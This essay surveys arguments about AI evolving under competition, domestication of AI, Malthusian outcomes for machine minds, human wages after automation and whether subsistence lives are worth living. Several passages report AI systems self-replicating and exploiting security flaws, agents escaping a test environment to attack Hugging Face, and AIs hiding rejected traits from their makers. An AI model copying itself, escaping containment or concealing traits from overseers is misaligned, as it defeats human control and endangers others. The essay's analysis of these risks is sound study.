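As Boudry and Friederich explain, Hendrycks also argues that the usual sources of altruism would be missing. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and partners who can return the favour. AI systems would not be related to humans, and if they were better than humans at everything, they would gain little from human favours. He assumes that many different AI systems will exist instead of one, that rivalry between companies and between states will continue, and that people will hand over more and more decisions to AI. He accepts that unprecedented worldwide coordination could prevent this outcome.

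Evolution among machines could also be very fast, because its speed depends on how quickly each round of copying happens. Suppose a type starts as one in a million of the population and grows 1% more than the rest in each round. It will make up half the population after about 1,400 rounds. That would take about 42,000 years for humans, at thirty years per generation, but less than four years for machines copied once a day.

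In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" settings, in which systems reproduce in the open. Müller told HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, that evolving AI would be "particularly hard to control".

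### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding. Breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals, whereas the results of breeding depend on what the breeder wants. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test AI systems are domesticated too, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild.

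Domesticated animals go feral when they regain control of their own breeding. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could be a grave danger to human societies if they gained control of their own reproduction and then competed for many generations. They also warn that domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight and armies may want lethal AI.

Planned design makes AI development still less like evolution in nature. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, and companies borrow ideas from each other, which mixes the lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing weakens natural selection, but the biologists warn that it is a danger. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains their comparison with bacteria, which can become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes from quite different bacteria. An AI might similarly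 work out what it needs to survive and spread, then find code that provides it.

Both points are sound, because one concerns whole systems and the other concerns their features. If a losing system can adopt the winner's best feature, selection between whole systems is weaker, but the feature spreads faster. A feature that made systems copy themselves more could therefore become dominant even if no single lineage did.

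Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition between companies need not make AI more dangerous. Airlines have competed for decades while flying became much safer, partly because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators punish them. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear power, since it has many more uses and engineers understand less about how it works, but they see no reason why this would favour selfish systems.

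*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and such tests can miss rare disasters. If a system does something catastrophic once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it, but a billion uses will produce about a thousand cases. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also chose animals by behaviour for millennia, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but developers could make a million copies of an AI system before noticing a fault, which breeders could not do with a dog.

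A more worrying possibility is that an AI understands what its makers are selecting for and hides the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so concealment cannot explain where selfishness comes from. This reply succeeds against Hendrycks's evolutionary explanation, but if selfishness can arise in some other way, such as by accident in training, selection would preserve the systems that hid it best.

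The comparison with domestic animals has a larger gap on the question of scarcity, because domestication can prevent AI from becoming hostile and still leave its population growth to whoever profits from it. Similarly, passengers' demand for safety made flying safer without limiting the number of flights. Boudry and Friederich mention that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Farmers bred so many cattle because each additional animal brought in enough money to cover its feed. The owners of perfectly obedient AI systems would have the same reason to add copies until the last one barely covered its running cost.

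### Who controls copying in 2026

At present, companies decide how many copies of their models to run, depending on demand and the computing they can afford. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run the models that developers have published. People therefore control almost all copying, though no single person or institution controls the total. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected companies to lead the production of digital minds too, at least for the first ten years.

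In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. He considers it a firmer basis for concern about dangerous AI than the theory that any intelligent system will seek power as a means to its goals. But he thinks the conditions for it don't exist today. In his reply to the biologists, he points out that whether a language model deceives its user has no effect on its future copies. He concludes that such a system has no interests of its own.

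This is convincing for one running copy, but less so for a series of models. In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for breeding in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. A company that keeps the model versions its customers use most does something similar. If flattery increases use, later models may flatter more, even if nobody chose that result and no model had it as a goal.

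Self-copying without permission would be a clearer step away from domestication. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that models have become much better at the individual skills self-replication would require, though mainly in controlled and simplified tests. Müller and colleagues accept that this self-copying did not result from evolution, but think it could allow evolution to begin.

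In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay thought this had erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI. The attack is good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but evolution would also require copies that differ, pass on their differences and reproduce over many generations.

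A comment on Boudry's blog offers computer viruses and worms as a long-running natural experiment. They have spread in the wild since the 1980s, and some change their own code, but they have not come close to taking over the internet. This precedent is weaker than it looks because most computer viruses, by Boudry and Friederich's own account, reproduce without a source of new variation. An AI that could usefully rewrite its own code would have one. However, the defenders would also have AI, and a large model is much harder to hide than a virus because it needs so much hardware.

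Regulators have no agreed way to tell when a system is close to evolving on its own. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply without measurable limits. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI. Boudry supports the biologists' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

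### Selection among companies and states

If people choose which AI systems to copy, selection may act on those people and their organisations. Suppose two companies start with equal capital and earn 20% a year on it. One reinvests 90% of its earnings in more machines, and the other reinvests half and spends the rest on its staff and neighbours. After thirty years the first has about eight times as much capital as the second. The company that cared less about things other than growth then owns most of the AI systems, even though every machine did what its owner wanted.

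*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a broader mechanism that does not require any AI to seek power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, organisations that still consult and provide for people are at a disadvantage to rivals that do not. Governments funded by revenue from machines have less reason to listen to citizens. These changes can reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich by replacing people can use their wealth to influence the law. People might remain nominally in charge while having less and less say in how many machines run or what they do.

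Selection among organisations is slower and less reliable than selection among bacteria. Boudry and Friederich treat human societies and empires as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution, because they grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce. Only about two hundred states exist, and few have disappeared through conquest since 1945. With so few competitors, luck can matter more than policy, and a successful state's policies may not survive a change of government.

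Selection through growth does not require losers to die. A careful company can survive with a tiny share of the market, but its restraint will then have almost no effect on the total number of copies. Organisations also imitate successful rivals, which spreads a policy faster than conquest would. The main difference from nature is that states can legally impose the same restrictions on every company in their territory, so that restraint is no disadvantage there. The competitive pressure then falls on the states, and how well they can resist it depends on the defences, inspections and treaties that any limit on copying would need.

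Foresight does not remove this pressure either. Boudry and Friederich expect natural selection to matter less as intelligence increases, because superintelligent systems would design their successors instead of leaving them to trial and error. They suggest that humans or AI could also free wild animals from the Malthusian trap. But rivals with excellent foresight may still design whatever grows fastest. They can see a bad outcome coming, but to avoid it they must also be able to trust each other or stop anyone who breaks an agreement.

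### Why competition might leave values unchanged

Carl Shulman argued in 2012, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in 2013, that even fierce competition might not change what agents ultimately want. An agent that cares about the far future has good reason to save and invest now, just as an agent that cares only about growth would. It can wait to spend its wealth on what it values until that wealth has grown much larger.

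Suppose two groups each own half of all resources. One wants only to grow, and the other wants the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible. If the second group spends 1% of its wealth each year on happiness while its rival spends nothing, it will be 37% as rich as its rival after a century and less than a twenty-thousandth as rich after a thousand years. If it reinvests everything instead, it keeps its half, so competition in this example eliminates impatience but not the wish for happy lives.

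The argument is a partial answer to Bostrom's fear that efficient agents will replace those that care about music and friendship. An agent can value these things without devoting many resources to them during the competition. It only needs to preserve its goals, which take up little storage compared with the rest of a mind.

However, abundance can still end even if values survive in this way. An agent that reinvests everything beyond its upkeep lives as frugally as one at subsistence, however much it owns. Income per head may be high, because the machines produce far more than their upkeep, but nobody enjoys the surplus. The agent must also know when to stop reinvesting. If a rival could always outgrow or attack it, it can never safely start spending, and the happy lives never come.

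Agents could stop waiting to use their resources once they have claimed everything within reach and can defend it with little effort. The reward for further investment also shrinks as growth slows, so an agent that stopped expanding late in the settlement of space would fall behind others only slowly. Its ability to keep what it had would then matter more than how fast it grew.

### Agents that value only growth

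In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how far this argument holds. He begins by separating labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard does the work, but in service of the parents' values. Human values might likewise still direct a world in which human labour is worth almost nothing. Carlsmith thinks that people will eventually be uncompetitive at nearly every job, so he asks whether their values could still compete through AI systems that act for them.

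He then divides bad competition into two kinds. In an arms race, or in Hanson's race to settle space, all the participants waste resources they would prefer to keep. They would all gain from an agreement to slow down, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help them reach one. The harder problem arises when holding certain values is itself a competitive advantage. Christiano calls the assumption that this does not happen the "strategy-stealing assumption", because it supposes that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for others.

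Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent he calls a "locust", which wants only to consume resources and grow as fast as possible. Suppose burning an entire galaxy lets an agent reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants to do something with galaxies, even if only to turn them into paperclips, has a reason not to burn them, but a locust has no such reason. If locusts travel at 80.8% of the speed of light and everyone else at 80%, then after a billion years the locusts will be 8 million light years ahead, about three times the distance to the nearest large galaxy, and will have taken everything on the way.

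Others cannot bargain with locusts as they could with ordinary rivals, because locusts want the waste itself. An agent that imitated them could still keep some resources if it knew how far the race would extend. It could burn everything it reached over the first nine-tenths of the distance and keep what lay in the last tenth. If matter were spread evenly through a sphere, that outer shell would contain 27% of the total. The agent would lose nearly three-quarters of what it wanted, and more if it misjudged where the race would end.

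Carlsmith acknowledges that nobody knows whether burning galaxies would speed up expansion at all. Defence might also be so easy that a slower agent could keep whatever it reached. But if attackers have the advantage, locusts would force their neighbours into an arms race, and the neighbours could not negotiate an end to it.

More ordinary differences could have similar effects. Some agents will refuse to lie or to use methods that cause great suffering, while their rivals will do both. An agent that wants to protect biological humans has to defend something fragile. An agent that does not mind if its descendants' values change can use fewer resources to prevent this. Some values may also spread more easily through persuasion. Carlsmith adds that the success of liberal societies over the past century is too short a record to show that good values win under every technology.

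Real agents would probably fall somewhere between locusts and us. Carlsmith expects pressure toward the locust end, because an agent that starts to value money or power for its own sake may be better at acquiring them. But which type competes best can depend on the environment, just as a shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land, so a mixture of types might persist.

Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "may well be false in important ways", and that the best futures would require limits on competition, at least against locust-like values. He also finds such limits frightening, since they could stop growth and learning or lead to tyranny. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value, but agreed that we would need serious precautions if defence in space proved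 too weak.

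## Whether people who own property would stay rich

If nobody limits competition among machine minds, they may multiply until most of them earn only enough to cover their running costs. People could still be rich if they owned the land, factories and computers the machines depended on.

Caplan and Hanson came close to agreeing on this outcome. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan summarises it as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". On this view, intelligent machines will be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for human workers, so wages will fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike. But people will consume far more than their wages because they will own land, capital and "vast numbers of robots". Hanson's summary sounds gloomier because he counts robots among our descendants. The few future humans who are not robots may keep a high average standard of living, while most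 of our descendants live near subsistence.

Suppose a trillion machine workers each earn one unit a year, which exactly covers their upkeep, and wages make up 60% of output. If ten billion people own everything else, they receive about 67 units each. Average income across people and machines is only about 1.65 units, so a world that looks Malthusian on average can contain ten billion much richer people. Whether 67 units would make them rich depends on the cost of maintaining a human body. If feeding and housing one person costs as much as running a hundred machines, these owners cannot support themselves until the number of machines has grown by half.

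In *Good News About Subsistence*, Caplan argues that a family can raise its income per head by having fewer children, whatever its neighbours do. If the neighbours' children threaten to lower wages, he advises parents to put the money they save into a trust that holds land, capital or other assets that gain value as population grows. If a fortune doubles each generation, a family that also doubles in number keeps the same wealth per head, while a family that stays the same size has eight times as much per head after three generations. Caplan accepts that careful families will become a small part of the population, but they will not die out as long as they have enough children to replace themselves.

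The arithmetic is sound for families that have something to save. Everyone else would still depend on wages.

### Human wages after full automation

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett guesses that the chance of human wages falling below what a person needs to survive is 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. He assumes that AGI can replace people in every task, including physical work and any new jobs that appear, so adding machines has the same effect as adding workers.

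At first, the machines may multiply faster than the buildings, roads and equipment that make workers productive. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project. If capital has a weight of 0.4 in production, and the number of workers grows a hundredfold while capital doubles, wages fall by about 79%. But machines can also build railways and do research, so Barnett thinks technology might keep wages stable or even raise them for many years.

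His long-run argument depends on fixed factors. Output can be written as

Y = A · L^α · K^β · R^b

where L is human and machine labour, K is capital, R is the fixed factor and the exponents add up to one. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of g while technology and land stay the same, wages change by a factor of g^(−b). Once technology nears its physical limits, A can no longer rise to make up the difference.

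In an economy with only human workers, deaths would eventually stop wages from falling below subsistence. If machines cost less to run than a person costs to feed, deaths would no longer prevent this.

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the task at which they are least far behind machines. Barnett answers that this guarantees employment at some wage, but the wage may be too low to live on. Suppose a machine that costs 50 cents an hour can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The person should cook, because each meal takes the place of ten reports if the machine cooks it and only one if the person does. But the machine can cook a meal for 5 cents, so the person can earn no more than 5 cents an hour.

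The economist Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that people who expect robots to lower wages often overlook a necessary condition. In a simple model, wages reliably fall only if the extra workers crowd each other, for instance by sharing a fixed amount of land. Adding robots is like adding people, and doubling the number of workers along with all their tools leaves wages unchanged. A robot may need only a little electricity to do a person's work, but if that electricity can produce something valuable, its owner can charge a high price for it.

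At present that effect is weak. About 5% of the world's income goes to owners of natural resources, and with b at 0.05, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital lowers wages by only 29%. Productivity growth of 1% a year would make up that loss in 35 years. With b at 0.3, the same increase lowers wages by 87%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on land's share, which may rise as machines fill the available space.

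Trammell also describes how wages could fall without crowding. Suppose one sector uses machines alone, while another uses people with tools, and the tools have a weight of one-third in production. If machine-only production becomes four times as productive, investors move capital out of the human sector until wages have halved. To keep wages steady, the technology that helps human workers must improve half as fast as the technology in the machine-only sector.

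In the comments, Barnett said that these were almost exactly his own conditions, and that he found them fairly plausible. Trammell replied that he might be more pessimistic than Barnett, because investors could move capital away from human work. So they disagree less about the economics than their conclusions suggest.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. If people can only do tasks up to some level of complexity, and machines pass that level, wages collapse. Wages may fall even earlier if automation outpaces investment. Trammell objects to a calculation of where wages would settle, because it depends on an arbitrary choice about how to model the move to full automation. His objection concerns the level of wages,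 so the description of the race can still hold.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. In his model, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the computing needed to do their work. Computing is scarce at first. Estimates of a brain's computing power range from 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, so they could match at most 100,000 brains. As computing grows, labour's share of income approaches zero, but total wages end up no lower than before AGI.

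In his proof, Restrepo imagines sending a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce what they did before. In a competitive market, their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much, or moving them would raise total output. This argument fails if the zone needs land, because the zone would have to compete for that land with the machine economy. Restrepo acknowledges this but notes that wages and land rents combined would still rise. The same problem arises with tools, since the zone would have to pay as much for them as they could earn in the machine economy.

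Restrepo's result also concerns total wages, so a single profession can still lose much of its pay suddenly once software can do its last remaining task. Higher land rents make up for lower wages only if the people who lose wages own land.

### When a smaller share becomes poverty

Human owners could also fall behind machines, even while getting richer. Suppose people and machines start with equal wealth, and human wealth grows by 20% a year while machine-held wealth grows by 30%. After 50 years, human wealth is about 9,100 times larger but equals 1.8% of machine-held wealth. This could not happen in Caplan's version, where robots spend all their wages on upkeep and have nothing to save. For people to fall behind in this way, machines must be able to legally own property and earn more than they need, or there must be companies that no person controls.

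People in the example are far richer unless something they need becomes scarce. In Barnett's illustration, machines bid up the price of land because they can use it to run computers, until a person's wages no longer buy enough food. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, had written that superhuman machines might bring a "Malthusian destiny". Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, modeled what he called a "Malthusian race", treating people and artificially intelligent agents symmetrically.

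The table adds food to the example, under the assumptions that people initially spend 1% of their income on the land that feeds them, each person's income rises in proportion to their own wealth, and the price of land rises in proportion to everyone's combined wealth.

| Years | Human wealth (start = 1) | Machine-held wealth (start = 1) | Human wealth relative to machine-held | Share of human income needed for land |
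|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 25 | 95 | 706 | 14% | 4% |
| 50 | 9,100 | 498,000 | 1.8% | 28% |
| 66 | 168,000 | 33 million | 0.5% | 99% |

After 66 years, people have 168,000 times their original wealth, measured in manufactured goods, but can barely pay for food. Their relative loss becomes absolute because land prices grow faster than their wealth. If land prices rose by only 15% a year, food would take a smaller share of people's income every year, however rich the machines became. If the human population also grew, each person would have less wealth, so land prices would have to rise even more slowly for food to stay affordable. Anyone who owned enough land to feed themselves would be safe from the price increase.

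Better ways of making food could delay the problem. Ten billion people need about one terawatt of food energy, while roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the earth. If factories could turn a tenth of their sunlight into food, people would need only 1 part in 17,000 of the sunlight reaching the earth. At the growth rates in the example, the human share of all wealth would take about 120 years to fall that low.

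Automated goods can become cheap without making land expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which people consume a basic resource directly or use it to make automated goods, and pay rent for a good in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose there are 100 units of the resource, and people always spend as much on rent as on direct consumption. If 60 units go into automated goods, people consume 40 directly and pay 40 in rent. If automation reduces the 60 to 20, direct consumption rises to 80 and rent doubles to 80. But if cheaper goods raise demand so much that 70 units go into making them, rent falls to 30.

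Machines' ever-growing demand for computing may not keep land cheap in the same way, because data centres and their power supplies use land, while the automated goods in Song's model do not. Song tested the model only on synthetic numbers, relied heavily on AI tools to develop it, and says the proofs still need a final check by hand.

In the model, the share of a scarce good that people can use is a weighted average of their share of the scarce asset and their share of other purchasing power. If the asset is land and the weights are equal, people with 2% of other purchasing power and no land get the use of 1% of the land. If they also own all the land, they get the use of 51%. Owning whatever stays scarce can therefore protect people who have fallen far behind in everything else.

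Owning computers may offer less protection. In Song's simulations, the rent on a fixed stock of computing falls almost to zero as technology uses it more efficiently. The rent lasts only if computing capacity sets a hard limit on production. A trust like the one Caplan recommends would need to hold the right scarce asset, and its founders might have to choose it decades in advance.

### Which people own the capital

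Most people own very little of what would become valuable. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that a household with few skills but substantial wealth is partly protected from automation because it earns income from capital and from automation itself. The paper also assumes that automation makes existing equipment obsolete faster, so old factories protect their owners less than new ones do.

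Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), examine how unequal this protection would be. They think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Hammers are worth less when there are not enough hands to use them, so accumulating capital used to lower returns and raise wages. Once robots can do the work, owners can keep accumulating capital without lowering their returns.

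The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. The US income Gini would then exceed the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

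In practice, inequality could rise further, because poorer families hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which would contribute little to an automated economy. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be more useful for solar panels and robot factories. Shares are far more concentrated than houses. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1%. If the ten billion owners in the opening example divided their property income in these proportions, the poorer half would receive about 1.3 units each, barely more than a machine's upkeep, while the richest 1% would receive about 3,600 each.

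Countries would diverge as well. Poor countries have often caught up by importing equipment and know-how that made their workers more productive, but this would no longer work if robots can do the same work anywhere. Natural resources would help a few countries, but foreigners own many of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Trammell and Patel expect patient investors, rather than people with many children, to "inherit the earth". If a group doubles every thirty years, its growth dilutes each member's wealth by about 2.3% a year, which matters little if capital earns 20%. Saving an extra 3% of wealth each year would more than offset this. The high-fertility minorities that Darwin and Hanson described could therefore become most of the population while owning very little. If governments capped inequality, these groups would do better, because having more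 children would no longer mean leaving each one poorer. Redistribution can relieve poverty now, but it weakens a financial reason to have small families.

AI systems might have an advantage over human investors, as large investors do over small ones. A reader of *Capital in the 22nd Century* argued that AI systems will end up owning nearly all the capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and AI will recognise the valuable ones first. That could explain a gap like the one between 20% and 30% in the example. Trammell and Patel expect people with the same budget to get equally good AI advice. Such advice would narrow the gap if the advisers were loyal to their clients and the clients could buy the best investments.

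Taxes on capital could spread its income, but investors can avoid them by building elsewhere. Trammell and Patel calculate that if all new investment went to the one of two countries with lower taxes, that country would hold twice as much of the investors' capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Investors cannot move land, but a tax on natural resources can raise no more than their share of income, which is now about 5%. Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100% if robots and solar panels fill the world. A land tax could then raise the most when wages were lowest. However, it would also burden people who survive by farming their own valuable plots, unless the government exempted them or refunded the tax.

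This would fit Korinek and Stiglitz's conclusion that, under plausible conditions, taxes that don't distort people's choices could compensate those who lose out from AI. Barnett is also fairly optimistic about human welfare, because people who cannot live on wages may have investments, government payments or charity. But each of these depends on others respecting people's claims after those people have lost economic power.

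### Whether the claims would be secure

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. Rivals might gradually obtain their resources until the eudaemonic agents died out. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and of wealth kept shrinking. Caplan's outnumbered descendants would be outcompeted only in the second sense.

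Bostrom considers even that outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more meaningful lives. Someone concerned only with the people who already exist need not agree. But Bostrom also doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property from theft or unfavourable laws.

Fast growth would reduce the machines' incentive to steal from people. After 50 years in the example, machines could increase their wealth by 1.8% if they took everything people owned, but they would gain as much by waiting about 25 days. This argument is weaker if people own much of the land, since the machines cannot get more land by waiting, and it no longer holds once growth stops. People's property might therefore be safer during the boom than when scarcity returned.

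Machines that owned property and competed with one another would also have a reason to keep the law stable. Suppose ten equal groups of machines hold 98% of all wealth and people hold the rest. If the groups seized and divided the human share, each would gain about 2% of what it already had. Each would still lose on average if the precedent raised its risk of losing everything by more than two percentage points.

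But machines might not regard taking human property as a precedent for taking one another's. European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while taking land from Native Americans. Machines could similarly agree that only minds like theirs can own land, especially if they could settle disputes without human courts. Shared law would protect people better if many machines and people depended on the same contracts, companies and land titles, so that nobody could cancel the human claims without putting the others in doubt.

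Bostrom adds that in a war over resources, eudaemonic agents could form alliances with some of their rivals. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they were permanently committed to an ally. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side early could then be safe forever, provided nobody had used a weapon that killed everyone. He regards this as a destructive and risky way to reach a stable order. People would also need something worth offering while the alliances were forming, so their position would be stronger before machines had taken over most of the work and the fighting.

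Political power might protect property even after human labour has lost its value. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep a say in government because they could still cause serious damage. The reader who expected AI to own the capital replied that a biological weapon is much more dangerous to people than to a state run by machines. Governments would also have reason to restrict a population that threatened them. This reply is convincing about threats of violence. Elections and courts might last longer, although *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that governments may neglect citizens they no longer need.

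Even a small annual risk of expropriation becomes serious over long periods. At 1% a year, owners have a 61% chance of keeping their property for 50 years, a 37% chance of keeping it for a century, and about 1 chance in 23,000 of keeping it for a thousand years. People who lose everything today can usually earn a living and start again. If wages were too low to live on, they would have to rely on charity from other owners or on a government that still felt obliged to support them.

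## Whether life at subsistence would be bad

Even if human owners keep their wealth, most minds in a world crowded with copies would earn just enough to survive. Bostrom thinks this could be a catastrophe, while Hanson thinks it could be good. They disagree about what such lives would be like and how much a very large number of modest lives is worth.

### Hanson's defence of poor lives

In a passage from his book on emulations quoted by Econlib, Hanson points out that almost every animal has lived near subsistence, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion people still do. Caplan asks whether a middle-class parent would feel better if told that their child faced the same fate as almost every animal in history. The parent would not, but they are comparing poverty with comfort, while Hanson is comparing it with never having lived.

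Hanson's *Hatin' On Farmers*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, responds to a New Yorker article that stressed the powerlessness, hard work and early deaths of ordinary Romans. Hanson accepts that they suffered hunger and sickness, but thinks they had "mostly lives worth living". He suspects that pity for the poor often serves to confirm the high status of those who feel it. His post *Poor Folks Do Smile* asked why rich people find a future full of poor people so horrifying. One reader answered that rich people are thinking of the poverty they can see, in which thousands starve every day. Someone who appears to be Hanson agreed that it would be better if the poor were rich, but not that it would be better if they had never existed.

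People are bad at judging lives unlike their own. According to a 2015 article from Oxford University Press, we imagine being sent back to the thirteenth century, expect to be miserable there, and wrongly conclude that everyone who lived then was miserable. Hanson can use this against people who recoil from his world of ems. But the article says we make the same mistake about the future when we assume that people born among the gadgets of *Star Trek* will be thrilled by them, because we would be. So minds that have always lived in simulated palaces may hardly notice them.

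Freedom from pain is a better reason than luxury to think that an em's life at subsistence might not be bad. An em in a virtual world need not feel hunger, cold or illness. Luxury would also add little to its expenses, because a simulated banquet costs very little compared with the hardware that runs the em. If a mind costs $1,000 a year to run and luxurious surroundings cost another $10, they raise the cost of subsistence by only 1%. Hanson adds that poverty would bring less shame where nearly everyone is poor.

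Ems might even be able to retire. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives the example of an em that costs $100 a year to run and has saved $10. At 1% interest, its savings earn ten cents a year, enough to run it forever at a thousandth of normal speed, so it would experience about a week every twenty years. Alexander notes that a war might destroy its data centre after what felt to the em like a few minutes.

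### A subsistence set by the price of children

In *Good News About Subsistence*, Caplan gives a separate reason why ordinary human families could be comfortable at subsistence. He argues that if children are very expensive while art, entertainment and virtual reality are cheap, people who can afford only enough children to replace themselves may still live well.

In the earlier example of a parent who spends a quarter of their income on children, a child cost 5 units and subsistence was 20. If a child costs 50, subsistence is 200, and the parent has 150 left to live on. Someone willing to go without a child could live on all 200. Caplan concludes that people in such a world would just care more about having children than we do, and would not be struggling to feed them.

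Selection could erode this comfort. A parent who spends half their income on children can replace themselves on an income of 100. Such families would gradually displace the others, leaving each parent with 50 to spend on themselves. Digital minds may lack this comfort altogether, since a copy costs no more to run than its original and an investor can pay for it. Cheap entertainment would still benefit them if they had time to enjoy it.

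### What surveys of the poor can show

Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports survey evidence that people with very little are less satisfied with their lives than richer people are. Gallup, the polling company, asks people around the world to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst life they can imagine for themselves, to 10, the best. National averages range from below 4 in some very poor countries to above 7 in the richest. Each doubling of income tends to go with a rise of about the same size on the ladder.

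These answers show that poverty makes life worse, which Hanson accepts, but they don't show whether it makes life not worth living. No rung marks that point, and someone who answers 3 may be glad to be alive. Gallup also asks people whether they smiled or laughed a lot the day before, and in most poor countries a majority say they did.

We can't learn much from either result about minds built for work. Much of what makes human poverty bad is hunger, disease and the death of children, which ems could avoid. A designed mind might also report satisfaction because its maker wanted it to.

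Memory can also make ems' accounts of their own lives misleading. The Slate Star Codex review describes an arrangement in which an em takes a holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, which work for 24 hours and then end. Every worker remembers a life of constant leisure and would describe it glowingly to an interviewer. Yet 1,000 of every 1,001 days that these minds experience are working days. Whether their lives are good depends on how those days feel, which the workers' answers about life as a whole would hardly reflect.

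### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

Hanson's defence assumes that minds at subsistence can enjoy something. Bostrom describes two ways competition might remove that ability or the chance to use it.

The first scenario begins with people who upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers then learn to separate the parts of a mind, such as its skill with numbers or language, and to connect a part of one mind to parts of others. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more, which encourages further standardisation. Uploads start to hire modules for one task after another, until they are paying others to make decisions about their own lives. An upload that insists on doing these things itself may enjoy them, but it produces less than its rivals and loses ground to them.

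The economy might come to consist of single modules, enormous colonies of modules, or systems as complex as a human mind but very different from one. To judge whether anything would be lost, Bostrom considers how we treat things larger and smaller than a person. We value companies and states only for what they do for people. A surgeon who removes a faulty piece of brain harms nobody if the rest then works better. If none of the new systems were conscious, the society could be immensely rich yet contain nobody who benefited. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

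The scenario requires that human-like minds lose the competition and that the winners lack consciousness. Bostrom admits that human-like minds might not lose. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module adapted to it, and both may need a matching decision-maker, in which case the most efficient unit could be about as complex as a human mind. But he sees no good reason to count on this. The assumption that the winners lack consciousness is at least as uncertain, since nobody knows which arrangements of modules would be conscious, and a large colony of them might be.

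### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but the activities that make life worthwhile become rare or disappear. People enjoy jokes, friendship, sport and music partly because the dispositions behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different environment, the most successful minds might be those that do nothing but intense, repetitive work to raise some measure of output by a tiny amount.

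Subsistence leaves a mind little time for anything but work. If a mind costs $1,000 a year to run and can earn that much only by working every available hour, it can't take an hour off to play unless the play makes it more productive. Early ems would have some slack, because Hanson expects wages to settle somewhat above running costs, but minds that need no leisure could work for less and take their jobs.

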